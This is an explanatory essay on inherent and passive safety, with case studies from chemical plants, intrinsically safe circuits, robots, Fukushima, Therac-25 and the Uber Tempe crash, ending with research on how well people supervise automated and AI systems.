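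The Board asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to set up an independent committee. The committee was to examine how the plant used and stored MIC, and to evaluate the studies that Bayer and the plant's earlier owners had made of alternative production methods. In March 2011, while the committee was working, Bayer abandoned its plan to restart MIC production, so the committee concentrated on the alternatives that the owners had already considered. Its findings are in the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

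Broadly, the owners could keep the existing process, make the pesticides without MIC, make MIC and use it immediately, or rearrange the equipment so that they stored and moved less of it. Bayer told the committee that it had identified 29 ways of making MIC and evaluated four in greater detail. The table compares those four with the existing process, using details from the chapter on alternatives in the National Research Council's *MIC and Pesticide Production at the Institute Plant* (2012).

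| Process | Main attractions | Main drawbacks at Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Existing (Union Carbide) | MIC 99.9% pure; equipment and approvals already in place | Uses highly toxic phosgene; relied on a large stock of liquid MIC |
| DuPont | Makes MIC as a gas that the next step can consume at once | Impurities at start-up; pesticide lines would need adapting to gas |
| Cyanate | Suits pesticides made in batches | About 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC; many small reactors that could leak |
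| Diphenylcarbonate | No chlorine or phosgene as inputs; simple process | Produces phenol, which is hazardous; one ingredient hard to obtain in the US |
| Enichem | Can avoid phosgene | Produces phenol; proven only at under 5% of the plant's scale |

Purity was partly a safety issue. The plant used MIC to make aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide, which Bayer sold as coated granules to reduce dust. Impure MIC could spoil the coating and create more dust, increasing the health risks. A process that protected the plant's neighbours might therefore have exposed the people spreading the pesticide to more of it.

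The committee found that no method was best in every category. The process Bayer chose put the surrounding community at higher risk because of the stored MIC, but it produced considerably less wastewater, which reduced the risk from polluted local rivers and streams. It was still not the best of the five on waste, which Bayer's own comparison rated "medium" for this process and "low" for the diphenylcarbonate process.

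An earlier decision at the plant shows the same conflict. Until 1977, Institute made another pesticide, carbaryl, without MIC. That process was highly corrosive and created a lot of waste, at a time when new American clean air and water laws were pressing companies to pollute less. In 1978 the plant switched to a process that used MIC. The yield rose from 86% to 92%, and carbaryl became the plant's largest use of MIC. The committee thought the overall risk from carbaryl might well have fallen despite the added MIC hazard, depending on how much harm the old pollution did and how likely a large MIC release was.

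Over the years, the owners cut the maximum stock of MIC from about 450 tonnes to 91, and in 2009 Bayer announced a further cut to 18. But a smaller stock is less of a buffer between the MIC unit and the pesticide lines, so staff have to stop and restart production more often. Accidents are most likely at those times, and the 2008 explosion happened during a start-up. The committee found no sign that Bayer had weighed this risk against the risk of storing more MIC when it chose 18 tonnes.

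An earlier owner, Rhône-Poulenc, had considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own MIC unit. Each unit would have held less MIC, but an accident could have happened in four times as many places, and the company dropped the idea.

The owners' comparison table covered operating costs, licence fees and the need for new government approval. It left out the amount of MIC in storage and the risk of a release into the community, whose residents a large leak would affect most. The committee recommended drawing on decision analysis, in which participants score each option on each criterion and state openly how much weight they give each criterion. This would let the neighbours and the company see where they differed, though it would not make them agree.

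### Electrical equipment in explosive gas

In electrical engineering, "intrinsically safe" has a different meaning. An explosion needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source. Intrinsically safe equipment carries too little energy to ignite flammable gas around it, even after certain faults. The gas is still there, so the plant is not inherently safe against fire in the IAEA's sense. ICEweb's *Intrinsic Safety, Barriers and Isolators*, an engineering reference page, quotes a definition that applies to "a specific hazardous atmospheric mixture", so even the formal label depends on the gas.

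A typical installation has a temperature transmitter in the hazardous area, connected by a cable to a barrier in the safe area. In a Zener barrier, a resistor limits the current and a diode limits the voltage. If the incoming voltage rises too high, the diode diverts current to earth and a fuse blows. The barrier gives no protection without the earth connection, so its intrinsic safety depends on someone installing the earth wire correctly and maintaining it. A galvanic isolator does not need that connection for safety.

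To approve a loop, an engineer checks that the maximum voltage, current and power the barrier can deliver during a fault are no more than the transmitter can safely receive. The cable needs its own check because it stores electrical energy that the barrier cannot hold back, and a break or short circuit could release that energy in a spark. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so a longer cable, which has more capacitance, stores more.

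Friend (2020), in *How to calculate an Intrinsically Safe loop approval*, works through a 28-volt example for the most easily ignited gases. The permitted capacitance is 83 nanofarads (nF). The transmitter accounts for 20 nF, and the cable has 95 nF per kilometre. For the other limits, suppose that the barrier passes at most 93 milliamps and that the transmitter can safely take 30 volts and 100 milliamps, which are typical figures. With 600 metres of cable, the comparison is:

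| Quantity | Barrier | Transmitter and cable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Delivers up to 28 V | Transmitter accepts 30 V | Pass |
| Current | Delivers up to 93 mA | Transmitter accepts 100 mA | Pass |
| Capacitance | Permits 83 nF | 20 nF + 57 nF = 77 nF | Pass |

The longest permissible cable follows from the capacitance left over for it:

(83 − 20) ÷ 95 = 0.66 km, or about 660 metres

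If the cable is a kilometre long, the total capacitance is 115 nF and the loop fails the capacitance check, even though the barrier and transmitter are the same. The engineer would also have to check power and inductance, which, like capacitance, lets a circuit store energy.

The limit of 83 nF is for gas group IIC, which includes hydrogen. Gases in group IIB, such as ethylene, are harder to ignite, so the capacitance limit at the same voltage is 650 nF. That limit would allow more than six kilometres of the cable, so the one kilometre passes easily. The same equipment is therefore intrinsically safe around ethylene but not around hydrogen.

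New evidence can also change whether a circuit counts as safe. Before 2002 the capacitance limit for group IIC at 28 volts was 130 nF, so the kilometre-long loop would have passed. After tests in Germany, the standards committees reduced the limit to 83 nF. Friend warns that when engineers fit new isolators in plants built before the change, the old cables may fail the calculation.

One of his remedies is to reclassify the area as Zone 2, where explosive gas is unlikely in normal operation and would not last long. The calculation for Zone 2 equipment can leave out a safety factor of 1.5, which raises the limit to 272 nF. This is reasonable if gas is rare there. But reclassifying the area does not make gas any rarer, and an engineer who needs a long cable has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

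The safety claim also depends on the air around the equipment, because certification assumes ordinary atmospheric conditions. ICEweb notes that equipment in a mixture of hydrogen and pure oxygen needs its own risk analysis. The latest international standard extends the permitted air pressure down to 60 kilopascals, roughly the pressure at 4,000 metres above sea level, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres Part 11 Equipment Protection by Intrinsic Safety* (2024).

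### Force-limited robots and their tools

Manufacturers sell some robot arms for work beside people without a fence. A force-limited arm stops or gives way when it pushes too hard against something. This feature alone doesn't make the arm safe, because how badly a contact injures someone depends on more than force.

Pressure is force divided by area. Suppose an arm is limited to pushing with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. If it pushes through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If it pushes through the tip of a blade with an area of one square millimetre, the pressure is 10,000 newtons per square centimetre, a thousand times as much. The blade would cut a person even if the force limit worked perfectly. A hot tool could burn someone with hardly any force. On many arms the limit relies on sensors and a controller,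 which makes it active protection.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, separates the safety of the robot from the safety of its application. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the object being handled, the task and the surroundings. The 2025 edition refers to a "collaborative application" instead of a "collaborative robot", because a robot arm on its own cannot be shown to be safe for working with people. Part 2 also includes limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, which ISO previously published in a separate document.

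The company that builds the application therefore has to assess the knife as well as the robot arm. It might cover the blade, fence off the cutting area or stop the robot when someone comes near. If a factory later replaces a soft gripper with a knife, it has a different application to assess, even though the arm and its software have not changed.

### Why relative safety is still useful

Inherent safety is real even though it depends on the hazard and the population. Added safeguards depend on them too. Early car airbags protected people in serious collisions, but in some minor ones they injured or killed small passengers who would otherwise have escaped serious harm. Engineers who reject inherent safety because of this dependence would have to reject airbags too.

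Often one process is inherently safer than another by a wide margin. Manufacturers used to make acrylate esters, ingredients of paints and plastics, from acetylene, carbon monoxide and hydrogen chloride, using nickel carbonyl, which is toxic and a suspected carcinogen. Most now start by oxidising propylene. Hendershot considers the newer process clearly inherently safer, but would not call it inherently safe, because propylene is flammable.

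A plant that Dow Chemical bought in Portugal shows the possible gains. The plant made and used phosgene, and received chlorine through a pipe that held 7,500 kg of liquid chlorine. Dow converted the pipe to chlorine gas, which cut the amount inside by 90%. Across the plant, it reduced the largest single stock of hazardous material from 50 tonnes to one. According to the Dow account in the Sandia National Laboratories slides, leaks became smaller and much less frequent, the risk to the public fell by several orders of magnitude, and the investment returned 46%. The reduction in stock is hard to dispute, but the risk figure depends on Dow's own modelling.

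Making a design safer does not always move the risk elsewhere. DuPont used to have methyl isocyanate (MIC) shipped from Institute, West Virginia, to its plant in La Porte, Texas. When the authorities restricted such shipments after Bhopal, DuPont began making MIC at La Porte and consuming it almost immediately. The process held only a few pounds at a time, with no storage. This removed the danger of a large MIC release both at La Porte and along the shipping route.

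Removing material also limits how much can escape even if every safeguard fails, as the National Research Council explains. Alarms, valves and procedures make a large release less likely, but if they all fail, the whole stock can still escape. Safeguards often fail together. Poor management, for example, can weaken alarms, maintenance and training all at once. If three layers of protection each fail once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a trillion times. At Bhopal the failures were not independent, so the real risk was far higher than such a calculation would suggest.

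Hendershot ranks the four kinds of protection by reliability, from inherent at the top to procedural at the bottom, and says this order "usually (but not always)" holds. One exception is a reduction in stored material that exists only as a rule. According to the Sandia slides, storing less material requires administrative control. If a company promises to keep a large tank one-fifth full, its neighbours depend on every future manager keeping that promise. A smaller tank would limit the amount stored even if the rule changed.

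## What happens to passive safety when conditions depart from the plan?

Even a safety system that needs no power or people depends on assumptions about the plant around it. An accident, neglected maintenance or a new use for old parts can break those assumptions. For example, many passive systems work only while a valve is open or a pipe is free of gas. Some safety researchers argue that safety is never a fixed property of a design, because someone always has to maintain it. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan supports their view. One reactor there had a cooling system that needed no pump, and a fail-safe feature probably helped to disable that system.

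### The isolation condenser at Unit 1

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, A and B, to remove decay heat after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of cold water and condensed, and the water ran back down to the reactor. The water in the tank slowly boiled away through a vent in the wall. According to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), the condensers could run for about eight hours without AC power or extra water.

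The condensers did need open valves. Each had four, two on the steam supply pipe and two on the return pipe. On each pipe, the valve inside the containment (the sealed vessel around the reactor) had an AC motor, and the valve outside ran on DC. Operators started and stopped a condenser with the outer valve on its return pipe, called 3A or 3B.

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. The reactor shut down automatically, the site lost its outside power and diesel generators started. At 14:52 both condensers came on by themselves. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the rate risked exceeding the operating manual's limit of 55°C per hour, which protects the metal from thermal stress, so the operators stopped both at 15:03. (Some operators later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had stopped them to check for a leak.) The operators then ran condenser A for two minutes at a time, starting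 at 15:17, 15:24 and 15:32. The reactor's pressure responded as it should, which is good evidence that the condenser was working. At 15:34 they stopped it again by closing valve 3A.

The tsunami reached Unit 1 less than three minutes later. Seawater flooded the generators and electrical panels, and the unit lost both AC and DC power. The control room lost its lights, instruments and controls.

The loss of power also triggered the fail-safe feature. The condenser pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a broken pipe could have released radioactive material. A detection circuit closed all four valves if it sensed the sudden rush of steam that a break would cause. Its designers had made a loss of DC power to the circuit produce the same signal as a break. Closing the valves was the safe response to a broken pipe, but the pipes were intact and the reactor needed cooling. The National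 Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) calls the shutdown of the condenser an unanticipated side effect of this circuit.

A valve needs 20 to 30 seconds of power to close, so the position of the inner valves depended on which supply failed first. They would have stayed open if the AC supply had failed first, but would have begun to close if the detection circuit had lost its DC supply while the AC was still on. The table gives the best estimates.

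| Valves | Motor | Condenser A after the flood | Condenser B after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (inside containment) | AC | Uncertain, probably mostly closed | Probably open |
| 2 (outside) | DC | Closed by the fail-safe signal | Closed by the fail-safe signal |
| 3 (outside) | DC | Already closed by operators | Already closed by operators |

### Who knew that cooling had stopped

At first the operators assumed that the condenser was working. Some DC power came back at about 18:00, and indicator lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators had closed 3A themselves, but 2A should have been open, so they suspected that the circuit had closed all four valves. At 18:18 they opened 2A and 3A, in case the inner valves had not closed completely. They heard and saw steam, and told the site's emergency response centre that the condenser was working.

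The steam soon stopped. At 18:25 the operators closed valve 3A again. *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1*, an analysis by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), explains that the operators were worried about the tank running out of water. TEPCO has also said that the operators thought the inner valves might be closed. They did not tell the emergency centre that they had closed 3A. By about 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser was not working and that the only option left was to pump in water.

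The emergency centre, in another building, did not fully understand this until about 23:50, some eight hours after the tsunami. Its display system had failed, and a gauge reading at 21:19, probably wrong, showed water 200 mm above the top of the fuel. The operators asked the centre for batteries to open the reactor's relief valves, because the fire pumps could not push water in against the high pressure. The person who took the request did not realise how urgent it was, and the centre did not act on it for several hours.

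The mistake wasted time, but correcting it sooner might not have saved the core. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had already ordered staff to prepare other ways of injecting water at about 17:10. The National Research Council reports that TEPCO later estimated that the water fell to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and that damage began at about 18:50. The operators reached the right conclusion at 18:30, perhaps twenty minutes before the damage began.

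Preparation before the accident would probably have helped more. TEPCO told the Science Council of Japan's working group that it had no manual and no training for a loss of all AC and DC power. Staff regularly tested the condenser valves, but one at a time so that no steam would flow into the condenser. The tests could show that a valve moved, but not that the condenser removed heat, and staff could not learn from them what a working condenser looked and sounded like. Under national guidance, plants were expected only to survive a "short" loss of power, which the authorities took to mean thirty minutes or less.

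### Would different valves have helped?

Units 2 to 6 had a different cooling system, in which the reactor's own steam drove a pump. Its valves were "fail-as-is", meaning they stayed where they were when power failed. At Unit 2 an operator restarted this system at 15:39, two minutes before the unit lost power. It ran for about seventy hours, although the operators could no longer control it.

The Science Council's working group concluded that fail-as-is valves, which hold their position when power is lost, would have kept Unit 1's condenser running for about eight more hours and delayed the meltdown. This is hard to reconcile with the group's own timeline. The operators had closed valve 3A at 15:34, so a fail-as-is valve would have stayed closed. Condenser A had run for only six of the previous thirty minutes, so the wave was more likely to arrive when the condenser was off.

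Fail-as-is valves would still have made recovery easier. The inner valves, which nobody could reach, would have stayed open, and the operators would have needed only enough DC power to open valve 3A. An analysis by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan suggests that condenser B's inner valves were still open on the day, and that staff might have started the condenser by opening its two outer valves with a portable battery.

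The fail-as-is design also has a drawback. If a pipe breaks just as the power fails, the valves stay open and steam keeps escaping. Designers had to choose which accident to guard against when the power failed, and at Unit 1 they chose a pipe break, which didn't happen. Unit 2's core eventually melted too, after its pump stopped working on 14 March.

Investigators still do not know how far valves 1A and 4A closed. When TEPCO checked the tank of condenser A in October 2011, it was 65% full, compared with a normal level of 80%, so the condenser cannot have removed much heat. The National Research Council infers that these two inner valves closed most of the way. A government inquiry had reached the same view, but the parliamentary inquiry rejected it, arguing that the DC supply could not have failed while there was still AC power to charge the batteries. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis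 of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) showed that the DC supply could fail in those conditions, because a flooded DC panel stops working whether or not the AC supply is on. But the regulator did not determine how far the two valves had closed.

Settling the question will require inspecting the inside of the containment. TEPCO's *Progress Status and Future Challenges of the Mid-and-Long-Term Roadmap toward Decommissioning* (2025) describes a plan to survey the reactor building with drones about 20 cm across, partly to look at valve 3A, where hydrogen may have collected. But 3A is outside the containment, so inspecting it would not reveal the position of the inner valves.

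### When nothing breaks but the cooling fails

The parliamentary inquiry had another explanation for the condenser's poor performance after 18:18. It thought hydrogen from the overheated core had clogged the tubes. If so, the condenser failed with its valves open and its pipes intact.

Natural circulation is vulnerable to this because the forces that drive it are small. The driving pressure is the difference in density between the cold and hot sides of the loop, multiplied by gravity and by the loop's height. For a difference of 50 kg/m³ over 10 metres:

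50 × 9.81 × 10 = 4,905 pascals, or about 4.9 kPa

This is about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. The main pumps of a large water-cooled reactor produce roughly a hundred times as much, enough to overcome obstructions that would stop natural circulation.

Some disturbances do little harm. Suppose dirt doubles the resistance of the pipes. The water slows down, so it gets hotter as it passes the heat source, and the difference in density grows. For a fixed supply of heat and ordinary turbulent flow, the flow rate varies with the cube root of the height divided by the resistance. Doubling the resistance therefore reduces the flow by only about 21%.

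A pocket of gas is much more serious. Suppose that the water on the cold side has a density of 800 kg/m³, and that gas fills 63 cm of the pipe through which it descends. The weight missing from that side is worth:

800 × 9.81 × 0.63 = 4,944 pascals, or about 4.9 kPa

In a loop ten metres high, a bubble less than a metre long can cancel the whole driving pressure and stop the circulation.

Engineers call this functional failure, meaning that every part works but the flow is too weak to provide enough cooling. An ordinary reliability calculation misses it because it combines only the chances of individual parts breaking. Analysts instead simulate the system many times, varying conditions such as the pool temperature, the roughness of the pipes and the amount of gas, and count how often the cooling falls short. This estimate can still miss failures caused by conditions they did not include.

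TEPCO's engineers ran a computer model of Unit 1 that assumed the condenser started properly at 18:18 and nobody turned it off. In the model, the condenser removed heat at first and the reactor's pressure dropped sharply. But the water had already fallen below the top of the fuel, and a condenser returns water to the reactor but doesn't add any. The hot metal cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which does not condense, and the gas collected in the condenser's tubes. By about 19:05 the reaction had produced some 20 kg of hydrogen and the condenser was removing almost no heat. The reactor vessel still failed, though later than it would have without the condenser.

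This simulation suggests that the eight-hour figure applied only if the condenser started before the core overheated, though it cannot establish what happened in the real tubes. By 18:18 the reactor had gone more than two and a half hours without effective cooling.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

Reusing a part can break an assumption that nobody knew they were making. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

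The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. If that beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, reused some of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out much of the protective hardware and relied on software for the checks.

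At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The patient received an enormous overdose. The same thing happened to a second patient three weeks later.

The Therac-20's software had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 entered unusual settings and kept blowing its fuses. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the university traced the problem to the software. The older machine's hardware interlocks had cut off the beam each time, so the fault had injured nobody. Years of safe operation had tested the software and the interlocks together, and provided little evidence about the software alone. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had left out programming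 errors, partly because the software had been tested and used so much.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people discounted early incidents because of overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. They describe similar reasoning at Boeing. The company told regulators that a subsystem planned for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker, and that this was enough evidence. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

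The Therac-20 still had a dangerous beam, so its interlocks were not inherent safety. But inherently safer plants can also make software look more reliable than it is. A control program that has run for years in a plant holding a few pounds of a toxic chemical has never had to prevent a disaster, so its clean record is no reason to trust it in a plant that holds tonnes.

### Safety as something people maintain

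Leveson later developed a general theory of accidents, which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises for people working on AI. She holds that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators as well as its equipment. This means that no component is safe by itself, and even a reliable one can contribute to an accident. The detection circuit at Unit 1 fits this description, since it responded to the loss of power as its designers had intended.

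On this view, safety lasts only as long as someone or something keeps the system within safe limits. This controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system's state, and an accurate model of how the system behaves. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality. At Unit 1, the operators could not see the state of the valves or move them, and the emergency centre relied on a mistaken understanding of the unit's condition for hours after the operators had corrected theirs.

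Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in a 1997 paper why the limits tend to wear away. People at work are under constant pressure to save money and effort, and he observed that defences are likely to degenerate "when pressure toward cost-effectiveness is dominating". A shortcut usually does no harm, so it becomes normal, and the next one starts from there. Work drifts towards the edge of what is safe, and people may not find out where the edge is until they cross it. Rasmussen thought this drift was predictable, which gives managers a chance to detect it through audits and incident reports.

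Maintenance is an obvious place for drift to begin. Kroll and colleagues point out that estimates of component failure rates tend to assume proper maintenance, but that organisations undervalue maintenance and often leave it out of their risk models.

### Do these arguments defeat inherent safety?

Leveson's claim that only whole systems are safe does not rule out inherently safe designs, because she uses "control" very broadly. As Dobbe explains, it covers limits built into the physical design as well as the actions of operators and automatic equipment. A plant designed without chlorine is "controlled" in this sense even when nobody is in it. With so broad a meaning, "safety requires control" is true almost by definition, so it is not an argument against removing hazards. Kroll and colleagues, who defend the systems view, say it is better to design points of hazard out and create "inherently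 safe" structures.

The claim about upkeep is stronger, because Rasmussen gives good reasons to expect pressure to reverse a safe design choice. But drift threatens some kinds of protection more than others. An alarm or a pump gets worse if people do nothing, because batteries run down and seals wear out, whereas an eliminated hazard returns only if somebody reintroduces it.

DuPont's plant at La Porte made methyl isocyanate and used it almost at once, so bad maintenance could have caused a leak of only the few pounds in the process. To put the town at risk of a large release, the company would have had to build a storage tank. That would have taken money, drawings and months of work, and people could have objected at each step. Cost pressure could still have favoured the tank, but the decision would have been visible, unlike a gradual decline in the quality of inspections.

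Rasmussen's argument is a stronger objection to passive systems, because the hazard is still there and the protection can decay without anyone noticing. Staff soon discover a fault in a pump that runs every day, but a standby condenser may sit idle for years. Operators at Tsuruga, another Japanese plant, had used theirs only twice in ten years. Such a system needs occasional tests under realistic conditions, like those Argonne's staff ran at EBR-II, because moving its valves one by one will not reveal gas in the tubes or a weak flow.

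Much of Rasmussen's evidence for drift comes from accident investigations, which select organisations whose defences did wear away. We therefore learn little from them about how many other organisations resisted the same pressures. It is reasonable to conclude from this record that organisations tend to drift, but not that they always will.

On both arguments, then, inherent safety needs upkeep but keeps most of its advantage. Once a hazard has been eliminated, upkeep consists mainly of reviewing proposed changes, which can wait if the reviewer is away for a month. By contrast, TEPCO estimates that staff at Unit 1 had about two and a half hours after the tsunami before the water level fell to the top of the fuel.

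## How well can people supervise automated systems?

People supervise automated systems well when they have time to think and can see what the system is doing, but badly when they have to watch for hours for a rare failure and then react within seconds. A plan that relies on a supervisor therefore needs as much scrutiny as a design that is claimed not to need one. Just as an engineer who designs a reactor with a grace period has to say which accidents it covers, a company that relies on a person to watch its system should say which failures that person will notice, how quickly, and what they can do about them.

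### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of supervision is so hard, writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore handle the rare, difficult cases while the computer does the routine work.

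Operators get worse at taking over from an automated system when they rarely have to do it. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

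Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

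Even watching an automated system is difficult, because people's attention declines when they look out for something that hardly ever happens. This decline is called vigilance loss. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep watching effectively for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but an operator can copy out figures without taking them in.

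Supervisors can also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Alert fatigue sets in when so many alarms have been false or trivial that people stop responding to them.

Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem, which is that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people, and then ask a person to check those decisions. She thought the supervisor could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable. She based her paper on other people's studies and ran no experiment, but a fatal crash 35 years later followed the pattern she described.

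### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo SUV was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from recorded data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

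| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches its label between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, not in the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
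| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes control | Starts to steer left |

The system detected the pedestrian in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

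Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the danger and the operator a chance to act, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation got broadly similar results with a dummy on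 a test track. Uber had solved the radar and brake problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018.

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. Uber had put two people in each vehicle until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more vehicles. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

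The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It described her distraction as typical of automation complacency, or paying too little attention to a system that seldom fails. Unlike the motivated observers in vigilance experiments, she chose to stream a programme. But Uber had good reason to expect such behaviour, because in the eleven months before the crash it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked.

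### Fitting the response into the time available

A supervisor can prevent an accident only if three steps fit within the grace period:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ grace period

In Tempe, the SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in plain view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. (The real margin was probably wider, because the calculation seems to ignore how much less ground a vehicle covers while braking.) Suppose an alert driver takes 0.7 seconds to notice the pedestrian, 0.4 to realise that she is crossing and 0.4 to brake:

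0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.5 seconds

This leaves 0.4 seconds to spare. The actual operator did not look up until 2.9 seconds after the curve, so detection alone took more time than she had. An alarm sounded as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for even the alert driver to brake fully. Uber's plan could therefore work only if the operator was already watching the road.

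At Fukushima, the emergency centre had two and a half hours, but it needed longer than that for diagnosis alone.

Bainbridge thought operators could shut a plant down by hand if they could safely leave the process alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) considers full automation suitable for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which leave no time for a person to intervene, if designers test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use.

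### People checking AI output

Many AI systems produce recommendations or reports for a person to check before anyone acts on them. The reviewer usually has more than a few seconds to do this, but automation bias remains a problem.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, each of whom read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results:

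| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Hospitals using a real product would probably see different figures. A more accurate system would mislead people less often, but research cited by the NTSB suggests that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

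In another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice helped participants greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reviews the study, adds that people defer to AI more when its answers are hard to verify. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

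Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so pairing a competent person with a competent model does not guarantee that they will do as well as the better of the two.

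*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors planted in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They caught 55% of errors four points off on the rating scale, but only 29% of those two points off. The AI had little influence on the experts' own ratings, which they revised 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong.

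People checking AI agents have similar trouble with small errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how to display an agent's work. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Companies could easily mistake such a result for better oversight, because speed and confidence are easier to measure than missed errors.

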